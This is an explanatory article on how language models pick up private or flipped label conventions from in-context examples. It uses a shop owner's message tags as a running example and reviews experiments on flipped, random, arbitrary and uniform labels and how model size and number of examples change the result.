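# How language models learn a user's private labelling conventions within one conversation

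## What a private labelling convention is and how it is tested

A labelling convention is a rule for which label goes with which kind of input. It is private when it holds for one person and not in general usage. People follow private conventions when they tag email, file papers in folders or give stars to films, and an outsider could easily get these wrong. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can often learn such a convention from a few labelled cases in a conversation and apply it to new ones. Sometimes they instead keep using a word in its usual sense, even though every case in the conversation contradicts it. Much of the evidence on when each happens comes from an experiment in which researchers swap the meanings of two familiar labels.

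### One inbox, three conventions

Suppose the owner of an online shop wants help sorting customer messages. She pastes a few old messages into a chat with a language model, writes her own tag after each, then adds a new message and asks the model to tag it. Most people would tag a message "urgent" if it needs an answer today and "routine" if it can wait, but the owner may use the tags differently.

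A shop owner sorting her messages may use arbitrary labels, which are unrelated to the task, such as "plum" for messages that need an answer today and "slate" for the rest. She may use flipped labels, with "routine" for messages that need an answer today and "urgent" for those that can wait. Few shop owners would do this on purpose, and the case matters mainly as an experiment. Or she may shift the boundary of a familiar label, so that "urgent" still marks pressing messages, but only those where money is at risk.

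| Message | Ordinary usage | Arbitrary labels | Flipped labels | Shifted boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You charged my card twice." | urgent | plum | routine | urgent |
| "How do I switch this projector on? My talk starts in an hour." | urgent | plum | routine | routine |
| "Will you have the lamp in green?" | routine | slate | urgent | routine |
| "Thank you, the scarf is lovely." | routine | slate | urgent | routine |

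Knowing English doesn't help with "plum" and "slate", and it leads to the wrong answer on every row of the flipped column. Under the shifted boundary, it leads to the right answer on three rows out of four. In that case, only the projector message shows that the owner has her own rule, and if she left it out, her other examples would all fit ordinary usage.

Contracts can mislead readers in the same way. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) describes a distribution agreement in which "Trademarks" covers only the names listed in an exhibit. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. Anyone who reads that clause alone will conclude that the distributor must also report a confusingly similar name that is not in the exhibit, because the clause gives no sign of the narrower definition. Wu and Xiao also wrote questions about made-up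 workplace vocabularies and withheld the definitions. The model DeepSeek V4 Flash got 44% of the questions wrong when the term was a common word with a new meaning and 25% when it was an invented word. The common words were probably harder because they already had a familiar meaning. Rarity cannot explain the difference, since invented words are rarer.

Private labels also turn up in ordinary work. *PaperRouter-Agent* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how five research students file papers in their own reference libraries. Some folders had plain topical names, such as "Diffusion Models in Medical Imaging". Others had shorthand names, such as "3D" or "UKG", whose meaning depended on what the student had already put there. Given only the folder names, the small model GPT-4o mini found 62% of the correct folders with its first suggestion when the names were plain, and 20% when they were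 shorthand. A fuller system built on the same model also used the papers inside the folders, and reached 72% and 52%. Only 18 papers belonged in shorthand folders, so the figures are rough, but the gain was larger for those folders, as one would expect. The papers in a folder show what its label means, as the shop owner's tagged messages do.

### Prompts, priors and kinds of model

A language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and computes how probable each possible continuation is. The shop owner's prompt consists of her tagged messages, which researchers call examples, demonstrations or shots, followed by the untagged one. The computation depends on the model's weights, billions of numbers that its developers set by training it on a very large body of text. This training produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers usually then train the model further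 on requests paired with good responses, which is called instruction tuning. The assistants that people chat with are instruction-tuned. Base models and instruction-tuned models behave differently when a user's labels contradict ordinary usage.

In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour in response to text in its prompt, without a change to its weights. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) gives a simple example. A base model is given a dozen lines, each with a sentence, an arrow and a label. A line about cold soup and a rude waiter ends in "bar", and a line about a gorgeous evening with old friends ends in "foo". The last line, about a place the writer would not go back to, has no label, and the model continues it with "bar". Nothing in its training connected "bar" with bad meals, so the connection must have come from the prompt.

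Older software learned a person's categories through training. *Train After You Measure* (2026) traces personal email sorting back to the 1990s and describes work that trained a separate classifier for each user on a few hundred of that user's messages. In-context learning needs no such training and does not change the model's weights, so if the shop owner opens a new conversation without her examples, the model will go back to reading "plum" as the fruit.

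The prior is what the model would answer without the user's examples, because of its training. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, call it the "pre-training preference". The prior is strong for "urgent" and "routine". There should be almost none for a pair of arbitrary labels, and researchers can test this. Kossen and colleagues labelled negative film reviews A and positive ones B, then swapped the labels. Models learned the two assignments about equally easily, whereas a prior for either letter would have made one assignment easier.

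### The flipped-label test

Ordinary labels make it hard to tell what a model has learned from a prompt. If the shop owner follows general usage and the model tags the projector message "urgent", it may have learned the rule from her examples, or it may have ignored her tags and relied on what "urgent" means in English. Both would produce the same tag on every message, so even a perfect score cannot distinguish them. If she swaps the labels, the model's prior and her examples give opposite answers for every message.

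In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) started from collections of short texts with two agreed labels, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. For each prompt they drew 16 examples of each class and swapped the labels, so that every positive review was labelled "negative" and vice versa. Then they added an unlabelled test review and recorded the model's answer. They did this for 100 test items per collection, with new examples each time, and marked the answers against the original labels.

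Because of that last step, a model that follows the examples faithfully has nearly all its answers marked wrong. Jerry Wei and Denny Zhou (2023), two members of the team, explain in their Google Research blog post *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* that a model that can override its prior should score lower as more of the labels are flipped.

A test might use ten new messages to the shop, five of which most people would call urgent and five routine. The owner's examples in the prompt all carry flipped tags. If the model tags the ten messages as most people would, it scores 10 out of 10 on the original key, and the examples have not changed its answers. If it tags them all by her convention, it scores 0, and the examples have overridden the prior. A score of 5 means the examples have weakened the prior but not replaced it, since the model still follows ordinary usage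 on half the messages.

Real models also make mistakes with ordinary labels, and this moves the bottom of the scale. Wei and colleagues point out that a model with 80% accuracy on unflipped examples would score 20%, not 0%, if it flipped its predictions perfectly. The same reasoning gives a rough estimate for scores in between. Let *a* be the model's accuracy with ordinary labels and *f* the share of messages on which it follows the flipped convention. If it separates the two kinds of message equally well in both conditions, its expected score *s* on the original key is

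*s* = (1 − *f*)*a* + *f*(1 − *a*), and so *f* = (*a* − *s*) / (2*a* − 1).

A model that gets nine of the ten messages right with ordinary tags and three after the flip has *f* = 0.6 / 0.8, so it follows the owner about three times in four.

Scores near the middle need more care than scores at either end, because a model that answers "urgent" to everything also gets 5 out of 10, as does one that guesses, on average. The test also needs equal numbers of both kinds of message. If eight of the ten were routine, a model that always answered "routine" would score 8 and would seem to be holding to its prior, even though it was ignoring the messages. Ten messages are also too few to draw a conclusion, since guessing gives 2 or fewer correct answers about 5% of the time. With 100 messages, guessing gives 40 or fewer correct answers less than 3% of the time.

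Flipping labels is different from randomising them. Wei and colleagues varied the share of flipped labels from none to all. In a two-class task, flipping half the labels makes them random, so there is no rule to learn. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) distinguishes the two setups by what counts as success. Experimenters who randomise labels still want the original correct answer and measure how much the noise harms performance, while those who flip labels want the model to infer the new relationship.

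That study marks answers against the flipped key, as Kossen and colleagues do, so a high score there means the model followed the examples. In a two-class task, 10% on the original key is the same result as 90% on the flipped key, so anyone comparing results across papers has to check which key the researchers used.

The "semantic override rate" that Krishna Kumar (2025) defines in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* cannot show whether a model has adopted a reversed meaning. It is the share of answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, but these labels always differ, so even a model that followed the examples perfectly would score zero. Kumar reports a rate of exactly zero in his tests of models with 1 to 12 billion weights, and wrongly takes this as evidence that a few examples cannot make such models adopt a reversed meaning. His ordinary accuracy figures are more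 useful. On one set of film reviews, the accuracy of an instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion weights fell from 92.5% with correct examples to 47.4% with flipped ones, so the flipped examples weakened the model's prior but did not override it.

His results also show why the 50% line applies only to two-class tasks. On news articles with more than two topics, where he permuted the labels instead of swapping a pair, the same model matched the true label 43.9% of the time and the permuted label 20.8%. More than a third of its answers matched neither. A low score on the true labels would not have revealed this, because an answer that is wrong by the true labels can also be wrong by the user's.

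Wei and colleagues ran a companion test with the arbitrary labels "foo" and "bar". These labels gave the model no prior to oppose, so they marked the answers in the normal way, and a model that learned nothing from the examples could only guess. The two tests are most useful together. A model that sorts messages correctly into "plum" and "slate" but fails with flipped tags can evidently learn a mapping from examples, and fails with the flipped tags because of its prior. If it fails with both, it may not have learned the mapping. The two results do differ in practice, since instruction tuning made models better with arbitrary labels and worse with flipped ones.

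### From labels to preferences

Researchers care about tests with flipped labels, such as calling good films bad, because a user's preferences pose a similar problem. The model has an expectation about people in general and a little evidence about one person who may be different. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two uses of in-context learning. In one, the examples only draw out an ability or knowledge the model already has. In the other, called in-context steerability, the model has to use new information in the prompt to override its priors, such as when it predicts a particular user's preferences. Flipped labels are an extreme case of the second use, since the prior is wrong about every label. Kossen and colleagues suggest, based on their own flipped-label results, that attempts to align a model's behaviour through its prompt may have difficulty overcoming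 what it learned in training.

Some experiments apply the method directly to preferences. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) swaps the labels "chosen" and "rejected" on a user's past choices between responses. *APM* (Spohn, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) uses something closer to arbitrary labels. It simulates users whose messages show a trait, such as enthusiasm, and randomly links each trait to a liking or a dislike for some style of reply. An enthusiastic user may want persuasive answers in one run and dislike them in the next, so stereotypes about enthusiastic people don't help a model predict what the user wants. Likes and dislikes are equally probable, so a model that ignores the user's history has an expected score of zero.

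The analogy between flipped labels and preferences assumes that the user only renames classes the model already separates. In the flipped-label test, the model can tell good reviews from bad ones before it sees any examples, so it only has to learn which name goes with which group. Two tags can be assigned to ten messages in 1,024 ways, but the test involves only two of these, the ordinary labelling and its reverse, and in principle one reliable example is enough to decide between them.

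People often sort the same items into different groups. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a contest in which four annotators rated, on a six-point scale, how sarcastic it is to answer "hi" when someone called Steve says "hi!". Two gave it 1, one gave it 2 and one gave it 3. One of the contest's tasks was to predict a particular annotator's rating, and Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* that in-context learning can do this effectively. Other benchmark tasks, which *PRISP* (2026) summarises, involve predicting which of 15 tags a particular user would put on a film, or how many stars that user would give a product. Kossen and colleagues asked models to tell apart private messages by two of their paper's authors, a division no model could have seen in training. Nearly all the models they tried did better than chance.

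Models can learn some new ways of sorting items from examples, but the flipped-label test does not measure that ability. A model could follow flipped tags perfectly and still tag the projector message "urgent" for an owner who uses that word only for messages about money.

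## How a model picks up which labels are in use

Before a model can learn which messages the shop owner tags "plum", it must learn that "plum" is a possible answer. Without her examples, it might tag a message "billing problem" or "high priority", or write her a paragraph of advice. From a few examples, it learns that she uses two tags, each a single word. It could learn this even if she had put the tags on the wrong messages.

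Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish two abilities. Task recognition is working out from the examples what the task and its possible labels are, and then answering from the prior. Task learning is working out which inputs go with which label. Imagine that the owner cuts the tags off her messages and hands over a pile of messages and a separate pile of tags. A model that only recognises tasks would answer exactly as before, because it never used the pairing. For messages *x*ᵢ with labels *y*ᵢ and a new message *x*, its answer *y* satisfies

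*p*(*y* | *x*, {(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ)}) = *p*(*y* | *x*, {*x*ᵢ}, {*y*ᵢ}).

The two piles would be enough for the model to learn the convention if the tags were "urgent" and "routine" and the owner used them as most people do. With "plum" and "slate", the model could learn from the piles which tags to use but not which messages each tag goes with, so this convention requires task learning.

### The random-label experiment

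*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) seemed to show that models do very little task learning. The researchers gave models 16 examples and replaced each correct label with one drawn at random from the same set of labels, so a positive film review might be labelled "negative". They tested six models, with 774 million to 175 billion weights, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points, and the models still did better than with no examples.

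Other changes lowered scores more. When Min and colleagues swapped the example texts for unrelated sentences from the news, scores mostly fell by 3 to 16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by a further 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label directly. They concluded that examples mainly convey the kind of text, the set of labels and the format, and that the model may get the link between text and label from its training.

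We can learn little about private conventions from this result, because random labels leave no rule to learn, and a sensible learner would rely on its prior expectations. The shop owner's tags, however odd, all follow the same rule. The random English words also followed no consistent rule, since the researchers paired them with texts at random. The researchers came closer to testing a private convention when they gave every example a wrong label, which in a two-class task flips the labels. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, then lost nearly 10 points on classification.

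Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, replied that the averages hid large differences between tasks. Across 17 datasets, accuracy fell by about 0.31 points for each percentage point of wrong labels. At that rate, randomising the labels in a two-class task, which makes half of them wrong, would lower accuracy by about 15 points. On a dataset of hate-speech posts, GPT-J scored as much as 80 points higher with correct labels than with entirely wrong ones. Where wrong labels made little difference, the models could often barely do the task even with correct ones.

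Part of this effect arises because wrong labels also change how often each label appears when one class is much more common than the other. When the researchers balanced the examples, the effect shrank but did not disappear. In a test much closer to a private convention, they replaced the usual labels with letters, numbers or random words, each tied to a single class. Models did better with these than with familiar labels assigned at random, so they must have used the pairings.

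### Measuring recognition and learning separately

Pan and colleagues ran three versions of the same tests on 16 datasets. The first used ordinary labels, correctly assigned. The second assigned ordinary labels at random, so only task recognition could help the model. The third used arbitrary labels, such as numbers, each tied to one class throughout a prompt, so the model had to learn the mapping. They drew a new assignment for every prompt because even "0" turned out to be associated with "negative".

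With random labels, accuracy stayed about the same regardless of the model's size or the number of examples. The smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, beat guessing by about 10 points with eight examples. With arbitrary labels, small models gained almost nothing from extra examples, while large ones improved steadily. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model and the 66-billion-weight OPT model did about as well with arbitrary labels as with correct, ordinary ones. Progress was slower on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

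Even the large models may not have learned anything very new. Pan and colleagues note that a model might connect an arbitrary label to a concept it already has, for example by treating "1" as another name for "positive". They say this could count as an advanced form of task recognition. Making such connections would be enough for a user who renames "urgent", but perhaps not for one who sorts her messages in an unusual way.

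The two abilities also seem to compete while a model is being trained. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found this in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, and also found that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning.

Instruction-tuned models also get much of their benefit from seeing the label set. In *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave four such models five examples each. Most of the gain came from correcting answers that had been outside the label set, such as "neutral" when the only options were "positive" and "negative", or that had used an unexpected wording. Among answers already in an acceptable form, the examples made about as many right answers wrong as they corrected. For three of the four models, listing the labels in the request worked about as well as giving examples. However, these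 were familiar tasks with ordinary labels, so the models had little left to learn about how inputs map to labels.

### Why the choice of words matters

Some private labels are easier to learn than others. Marinescu, Cho and Oermann (2025), in *On the relationship between the choice of representation and in-context learning*, propose that a label's probability is proportional to the product of two factors:

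*p*(label | text, examples) ∝ *q*(label | text, examples) × *p*(label | text).

The factor *p* is the prior, and *q* is what the examples add. The researchers assume that *q* is about the same whatever word names the class. Suppose the examples favour the right tag by 3 to 1. If the prior is even, the right tag has a probability of 75%. If the prior favours the wrong tag by 4 to 1 because of the words' usual meanings, that probability falls to 43%.

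To test the idea, researchers used a computer search to find label words for sentences expressing different emotions. They varied the quality of the words by changing how many sentences the search could use. For a Llama model with 70 billion weights and three emotions, ten sentences produced "biomedical", "malware" and "cloudy", 40 produced "panic", "rage" and "Cheers", and 70 produced "fear", "angry" and "happy". They then gave models with 1, 8 and 70 billion weights up to 40 examples using each set.

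Label sets that did well without examples generally stayed ahead as the researchers added examples. Sets in the middle gained the most, by 15 to 25 points. The best had little room to improve, and the worst often stayed near chance, although the largest model made progress with some of them. If this holds for other tasks, the shop owner would do better with "now" and "later" than with "plum" and "slate", and better with either pair than with words that suggest the wrong thing.

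Marinescu and colleagues offer another reading of the 2023 results. Accuracy starts much lower with arbitrary labels, so a small model could learn from its examples and still score below one shown ordinary labels assigned at random. This could explain why small models scored low with arbitrary labels, but not why extra examples hardly helped them, though extra examples also hardly helped the 1-billion-weight Llama with five emotions.

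### When every example has the same label

Sometimes one of the labels never appears in the examples. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six base models eight short descriptions, such as "barks, fetches sticks", each labelled "dog" or "cat". In one condition the labels were balanced, and in the other all eight were "cat". The models then read a new description of a dog, and an answer counted as correct if "dog" was more probable than "cat".

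| Model | Weights (billions) | Accuracy, balanced labels | Accuracy, all "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.8 | 53% | 0% |
| Pythia-1B | 1 | 56% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 51% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 | 60% | 12% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 | 70% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 86% | 0% |

The same collapse occurred with eight "dog" labels and a description of a cat. Some of the balanced scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing, so Qwen3-8B gives the clearest evidence. Its accuracy was still 42% when seven of the eight labels were "cat", but fell to 0% when all eight were. The position of the minority label also mattered. In a further test, a single "dog" example raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when it came last, and made no difference when it came first.

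Liu then used nonsense labels with four models. When all eight labels were "foo", the models gave "foo" a probability above 92%. When the labels came from a set of five nonsense words, the models gave those words a combined probability of 42 to 67%, and gave "dog" less than 0.2%.

Liu used activation patching to locate the effect inside Pythia-1B. This meant copying the output of three attention layers, which carry information between words, from a run with balanced labels into a run with eight "cat" labels. The probability of "dog" rose from 0.048 to 0.431, nearly matching the balanced run's 0.443.

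The effect may be weaker in a chat. Chat software wraps messages in a template, a set of markers that separate the user's text from the model's. Without a template, two instruction-tuned models scored 52 to 87 points lower with uniform labels than with balanced ones. With a template, the gap for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct fell to 18 points, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored higher with uniform labels. None of the models tested had more than 8 billion weights, so the results may not apply to the much larger models behind leading assistants.

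### Does this contradict Bayesian accounts?

Liu argues that the nonsense-label result is inconsistent with a well-known theory by Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. According to this theory, a model learns many "concepts" in training, which are patterns that run through whole documents. Biographies, for instance, often give a name and then a nationality. When the model reads a prompt, it infers which concept the examples share and weights each concept's prediction by how probable that concept now is:

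*p*(answer | prompt) = Σ *p*(answer | concept, prompt) × *p*(concept | prompt), summed over concepts.

After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the biography pattern becomes very probable, and the model completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

Uniform labels fit this theory well, as Liu accepts, because they are good evidence that the answer never changes. Suppose a model initially assigns a 1% probability to every answer being "cat", and 99% to "cat" and "dog" being equally common. Going by the labels alone, the probability of seeing eight "cat" labels is 1 if every answer is "cat" and 1 in 256 if the two are equally common. Those eight labels should therefore raise the model's probability of a constant answer from 1% to about 72%. A single "dog" would rule out a constant answer, which may be why Qwen3-8B's accuracy dropped so sharply between seven "cat" labels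 and eight.

Models may still read too much into a run of identical labels. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that models shown enough flips of a biased coin broadly updated as Bayes' rule requires, with most errors coming from poor priors. In a similar test, *BayesBench* (2026) found that larger models were often too confident, pushing their predictions towards 0 or 1. If every bias is equally likely at the start, eight heads in a row should give a 90% chance of another. If the odds favour the label "cat" by the same nine to one, a description more than nine times as typical of dogs as of cats should still get the label "dog". The collapse to 0% could have happened because models inferred a constant answer or because they were overconfident, and the accuracy figures are consistent with both explanations.

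When the nonsense labels vary, eight nonsense answers are still good evidence that the ninth will also be nonsense, even if they don't reveal which word it will be. Liu reasons instead that the five words match no coherent concept, so the model should be uncertain and "dog" should become likely again. A Stanford AI Lab blog post explaining the Bayesian theory treats the set of answers as evidence separate from the link between inputs and answers, and allows a concept to combine several parts. A model could therefore be confident about the kind of answer but unsure about the exact word, which roughly matches the probabilities.

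The paper's explanation is that a model treats the labels it has seen as a complete list of possible answers. Some of its results don't fit this. Between 33 and 58% of the probability went to words outside the nonsense set. In a version with four animals, Liu used only "cat", "bird" and "fish" in the examples. Two of the three models still answered "dog" for 44% and 46% of the dog descriptions, when guessing would give 25%. They had apparently inferred that the answers were animal names.

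Liu also found that the middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B favoured the right answer before later layers replaced it, and argues that no Bayesian calculation would do this. However, the Bayesian theory concerns a model's final probabilities, not the steps it takes to reach them. A model that first recognised a dog and then applied the rule "always answer cat" would show the same pattern across its layers.

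### If the first few tags are all the same

The shop owner could easily give a model examples that all have the same label by accident. If 80% of her messages are routine and she pastes in the first four of the day, there is a 41% chance that all four are tagged "slate". If the next message is "You charged my card twice", the model may well tag that "slate" too. Her case is harder than the one with four animals. A model can infer "dog" from "cat", "bird" and "fish", but it can't infer "plum" from "slate", even if it works out that there is another tag.

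She should therefore include at least one message of each kind, even if she has to search for an older urgent one. The last example mattered a lot in the dog and cat test, so putting the rarer tag near the end may help, but it could also make the model overuse that tag. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) describes a general tendency to favour both the most common label in the examples and the last one. Strictly alternating the tags is also risky, since Liu found that it sharply lowered the accuracy of Pythia models compared with a shuffled order.

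Someone building a tagging tool could also correct for the model's leaning. Fei and colleagues replace the new message with random words from the same kind of text and record the probability of each label. They then divide the model's probabilities for real messages by these baseline probabilities. This improved average scores considerably for GPT-J and GPT-3, but it requires access to the probabilities, which a person typing into a chat window doesn't usually have. The owner can instead list her tags in her request, as Long and colleagues did. The list would give the model the word "plum", but she would still need to include an example or explanation of what she means by it.

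## When examples override what a model already believes about a label

When the shop owner swaps the meanings of "urgent" and "routine", a model has overridden its prior if it follows her meanings clearly more often than chance. Whether it does depends on its size, the number of examples and how its developers trained it. These influences are hard to separate because the models researchers compare usually differ in several ways.

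### Large models and small ones

Wei and colleagues used their flipped-label experiment mainly to study the effect of model size. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex models, Google's PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights, and Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM. They put 32 examples in each two-class prompt and flipped a growing share of the labels.

With correct labels, larger models scored higher. As more of the example labels were flipped, small models' scores stayed fairly flat, often at 50% or above even when every label was wrong. Large models' scores fell much further. PaLM models got as low as 31%, and one OpenAI model dropped from 90.3% to 22.5%. If that model told the two classes apart equally well throughout, it followed the flipped labels on about 84% of the test items. Wei and Zhou identify it in their blog post as code-davinci-002, a base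 model for writing code, but the paper lists it as text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned InstructGPT model.

Size alone does not explain GPT-3's results. Its largest version has 175 billion weights, yet with every label flipped, its accuracy fell only to the level of guessing. Wei and colleagues counted it as a "small" model because it behaved like one, which makes their claim that small models cannot override their priors partly circular. They also had to assume how the InstructGPT and Codex models ranked by size, because OpenAI had not published those figures. The three PaLM models give the cleanest comparison because they share their training data and differ only in size.

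Size also helped when the model had no prior about the labels to override. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, small models lost more accuracy than large ones. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the two smaller PaLM models scored at about chance and the largest scored well above it. Two smaller Codex models were also near chance, while code-davinci-002 scored over 80%.

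Overriding a prior is harder than learning an arbitrary label. Wei and colleagues scored both tests against the user's labels, so a high score always meant following the examples, and models almost always scored higher with arbitrary labels than with flipped ones. The gap was widest for mid-sized models such as InstructGPT's text-curie-001, where it reached 74 points on film reviews.

In one exception to this pattern, even small models followed the flipped labels to some extent when separating subjective sentences from objective ones. The researchers could not explain this. Perhaps small models have learned the meanings of "subjective" and "objective" less well than those of "positive" and "negative", and so have less to override.

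### Small models move too

Kossen and colleagues dispute the claim that small models ignore flipped labels. They tested Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights, and measured performance at every possible number of examples. A language model computes a prediction before each word of its prompt, so a prompt with 50 labelled messages provides 50 tests, the first with no examples before it and the last with 49. Models that could do a task at all, including small ones, generally learned the flipped labels well enough to beat guessing.

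Krishna Kumar's figures support the same conclusion, although he draws the opposite one. His "semantic override rate" can only be zero. His abstract describes it as "correctness under flipped semantics", a useful measure that the paper actually reports as "prompt alignment". On film reviews, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 52.6% on this measure after eight flipped examples. Without examples, it had scored 90.4% by the ordinary labels, so the flipped examples moved it from using the ordinary meaning nearly every time to using each meaning about half the time.

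The other seven models varied widely. The table gives their accuracy, scored against the original labels, on the same film reviews with eight examples in the prompt. The last column estimates how often each model followed the flipped labels, assuming it told good reviews from bad equally well in both conditions. "Instruct" and "IT" mark instruction-tuned models, and the number before "B" is the number of weights in billions.

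| Model | Accuracy, correct examples | Accuracy, flipped examples | Estimated share following the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.9% | 37.4% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 92.5% | 47.4% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 52.1% | 48% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 90.7% | 55.8% | 43% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 91.8% | 60.9% | 37% |
| Gemma-3-12B-IT | 93.1% | 63.0% | 35% |
| Gemma-3-1B-IT | 84.2% | 66.9% | 25% |
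| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 90.7% | 81.6% | 11% |

The base Llama model, with 8 billion weights, gave the flipped label 62.6% of the time, a modest override despite the paper's subtitle, *Why Small LLMs Cannot Flip Their Labels*. Size explains little within this range. The Gemma model with 12 billion weights followed the examples less than the Llama model with 3 billion, and the Gemma model with 4 billion followed them less than the one with 1 billion. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights and four times as many examples, had only reached the level of guessing. The two papers used different sets of tasks, so this comparison is loose, but it suggests that size alone does not determine whether examples override what a model already believes. Newer models learn from far more text than GPT-3 did, which may matter as much as the number of weights.

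A low score on the original labels does not always mean that a model has adopted the user's. On a task about whether two sentences mean the same, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 34.8% with flipped examples but only 42.9% with correct ones, so it was doing the task badly either way. Flipped examples can even raise the score. On pairs of questions from the website Quora, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 40.6% without examples and 71.6% with eight flipped ones. The examples evidently helped the model identify the task, and it then answered from its prior.

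Gao and Gao found that examples and the usual meanings of labels can influence a model almost equally. They gave three base models with 3 to 4 billion weights a dozen examples with labels such as "animal" and "food", then swapped the two labels and ran the same prompts again. Comparing the runs let them separate the two effects. The examples contributed 2.7 to 2.9 nats and the usual meanings 2.2 to 2.7. A nat is a logarithmic unit, and 2.7 nats multiply the odds of an answer by about 15. The two effects add up to near certainty when the labels are ordinary, but they almost cancel when the labels are swapped, leaving the model with close to even odds.

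### Why larger models might give way more easily

Larger models are easier to override, even though they have had more capacity to learn what words mean. In *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, Shi and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation. They first repeated the test while varying the share of flipped labels, using 16 examples per prompt and 1,000 test prompts per dataset. Larger models were again more affected by the flipped labels, among both base and chat models.

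One theory concerns transformers, the kind of network behind language models, simplified enough to solve mathematically. In these networks, a small model concentrates on the few hidden features of the data that matter most. A larger model also covers minor features, so more of the prompt affects its answers. Wrong labels in the prompt therefore disrupt its answers more.

Wei and colleagues give the usual description of override, as an ability that emerges in large models, and call it a form of symbolic reasoning. In the theory of Shi and colleagues, it is closer to a side effect of being sensitive to everything in the prompt. Kossen and colleagues found that randomising the labels made the predictions of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights worse on all nine of their tasks, which fits the second view.

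The theory explains why a large model's answers change, but explains less clearly what they change to. If the flipped labels only disrupted the model's answers, its score would drift towards 50%, the level of guessing. To score 22.5%, the model has to give the opposite answer consistently, which means it has learned the rule in the flipped labels. Sensitivity to the prompt may be necessary but not sufficient for learning that rule.

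### How far more examples help

Krishna Kumar tested prompts with up to eight flipped examples. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by the ordinary labels fell from 87% with one flipped example to 76% with two, 69% with four and 47% with eight. Gemma-3-12B-IT's score fell from 90% to 63% over the same range. Both scores were still falling at eight examples, so the results cannot support his conclusion that prompting is unable to change what labels mean.

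His prompts also began by asking the model to classify the review's sentiment as "POS" or "NEG", and he kept that instruction when he flipped the labels, so the ordinary meaning was in the prompt as well as in the weights. Milder hints can also have an effect. Wei and colleagues normally wrote "Input" and "Output" around their examples. When they used task-specific wording instead, such as "Review" and "Sentiment", the smallest Codex model became worse at learning arbitrary labels on all three tasks they tried, while the largest hardly changed.

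Kossen and colleagues gave models as many examples as would fit in the prompt. When the task was to identify which of two people wrote a private message, accuracy rose with the number of examples and the size of the model. Models learned arbitrary labels for familiar classes more slowly than ordinary labels but faster than flipped ones.

With flipped labels, accuracy rose above chance but the models' predictions remained uncertain. The researchers measured this uncertainty with entropy, which is zero when a model gives one label all the probability and highest when it gives every label the same probability. For the Falcon model with 40 billion weights, average entropy on film reviews was 0.39 higher with flipped labels than with ordinary ones at the maximum number of examples. If the figure uses natural logarithms, as is usual, that is like the probability of the model's preferred label falling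 from 95% to about 72%. The gap was smaller for the largest Llama 2 model, at 0.17, but it appeared on every task.

The curves had also levelled off, whereas an ideal learner would keep improving as long as new examples kept contradicting its prior. Kossen and colleagues concluded that what a model learns about labels in training has "a lasting effect that cannot be surmounted by in-context observations". This goes beyond their data, since a flat curve can rise again with more examples, and they could not fit more in the prompt to check.

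Later models can take many more examples in a prompt. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model whose prompt can hold several long books, to judge the sentiment of financial news. They rotated the labels, so that "negative" became "neutral", "neutral" became "positive" and "positive" became "negative". With a few examples, the model did much worse than with ordinary labels, but with hundreds it did about as well. As the number of examples grew, its confidence fell and then recovered, perhaps because the old meanings had to weaken before the model could adopt the new ones.

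For that model and task, at least, the examples overrode the prior. Krishna Kumar cites the same paper as showing that smaller models struggle even with hundreds of examples, but the result with rotated labels comes from a large model. A shop owner is unlikely to paste hundreds of tagged messages into a chat, but a tool with access to her old mail could add them for her, making her prompt much more like the one that worked.

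The order of the examples matters as well as their number. Kossen and colleagues gave a model prompts containing equal numbers of ordinary and flipped labels. The ordinary labels came first in one version, the flipped labels came first in another, and the two alternated in a third. If the model weighted all examples equally, its predictions at the end of each prompt should have been the same, but they leaned towards whichever labels had come last.

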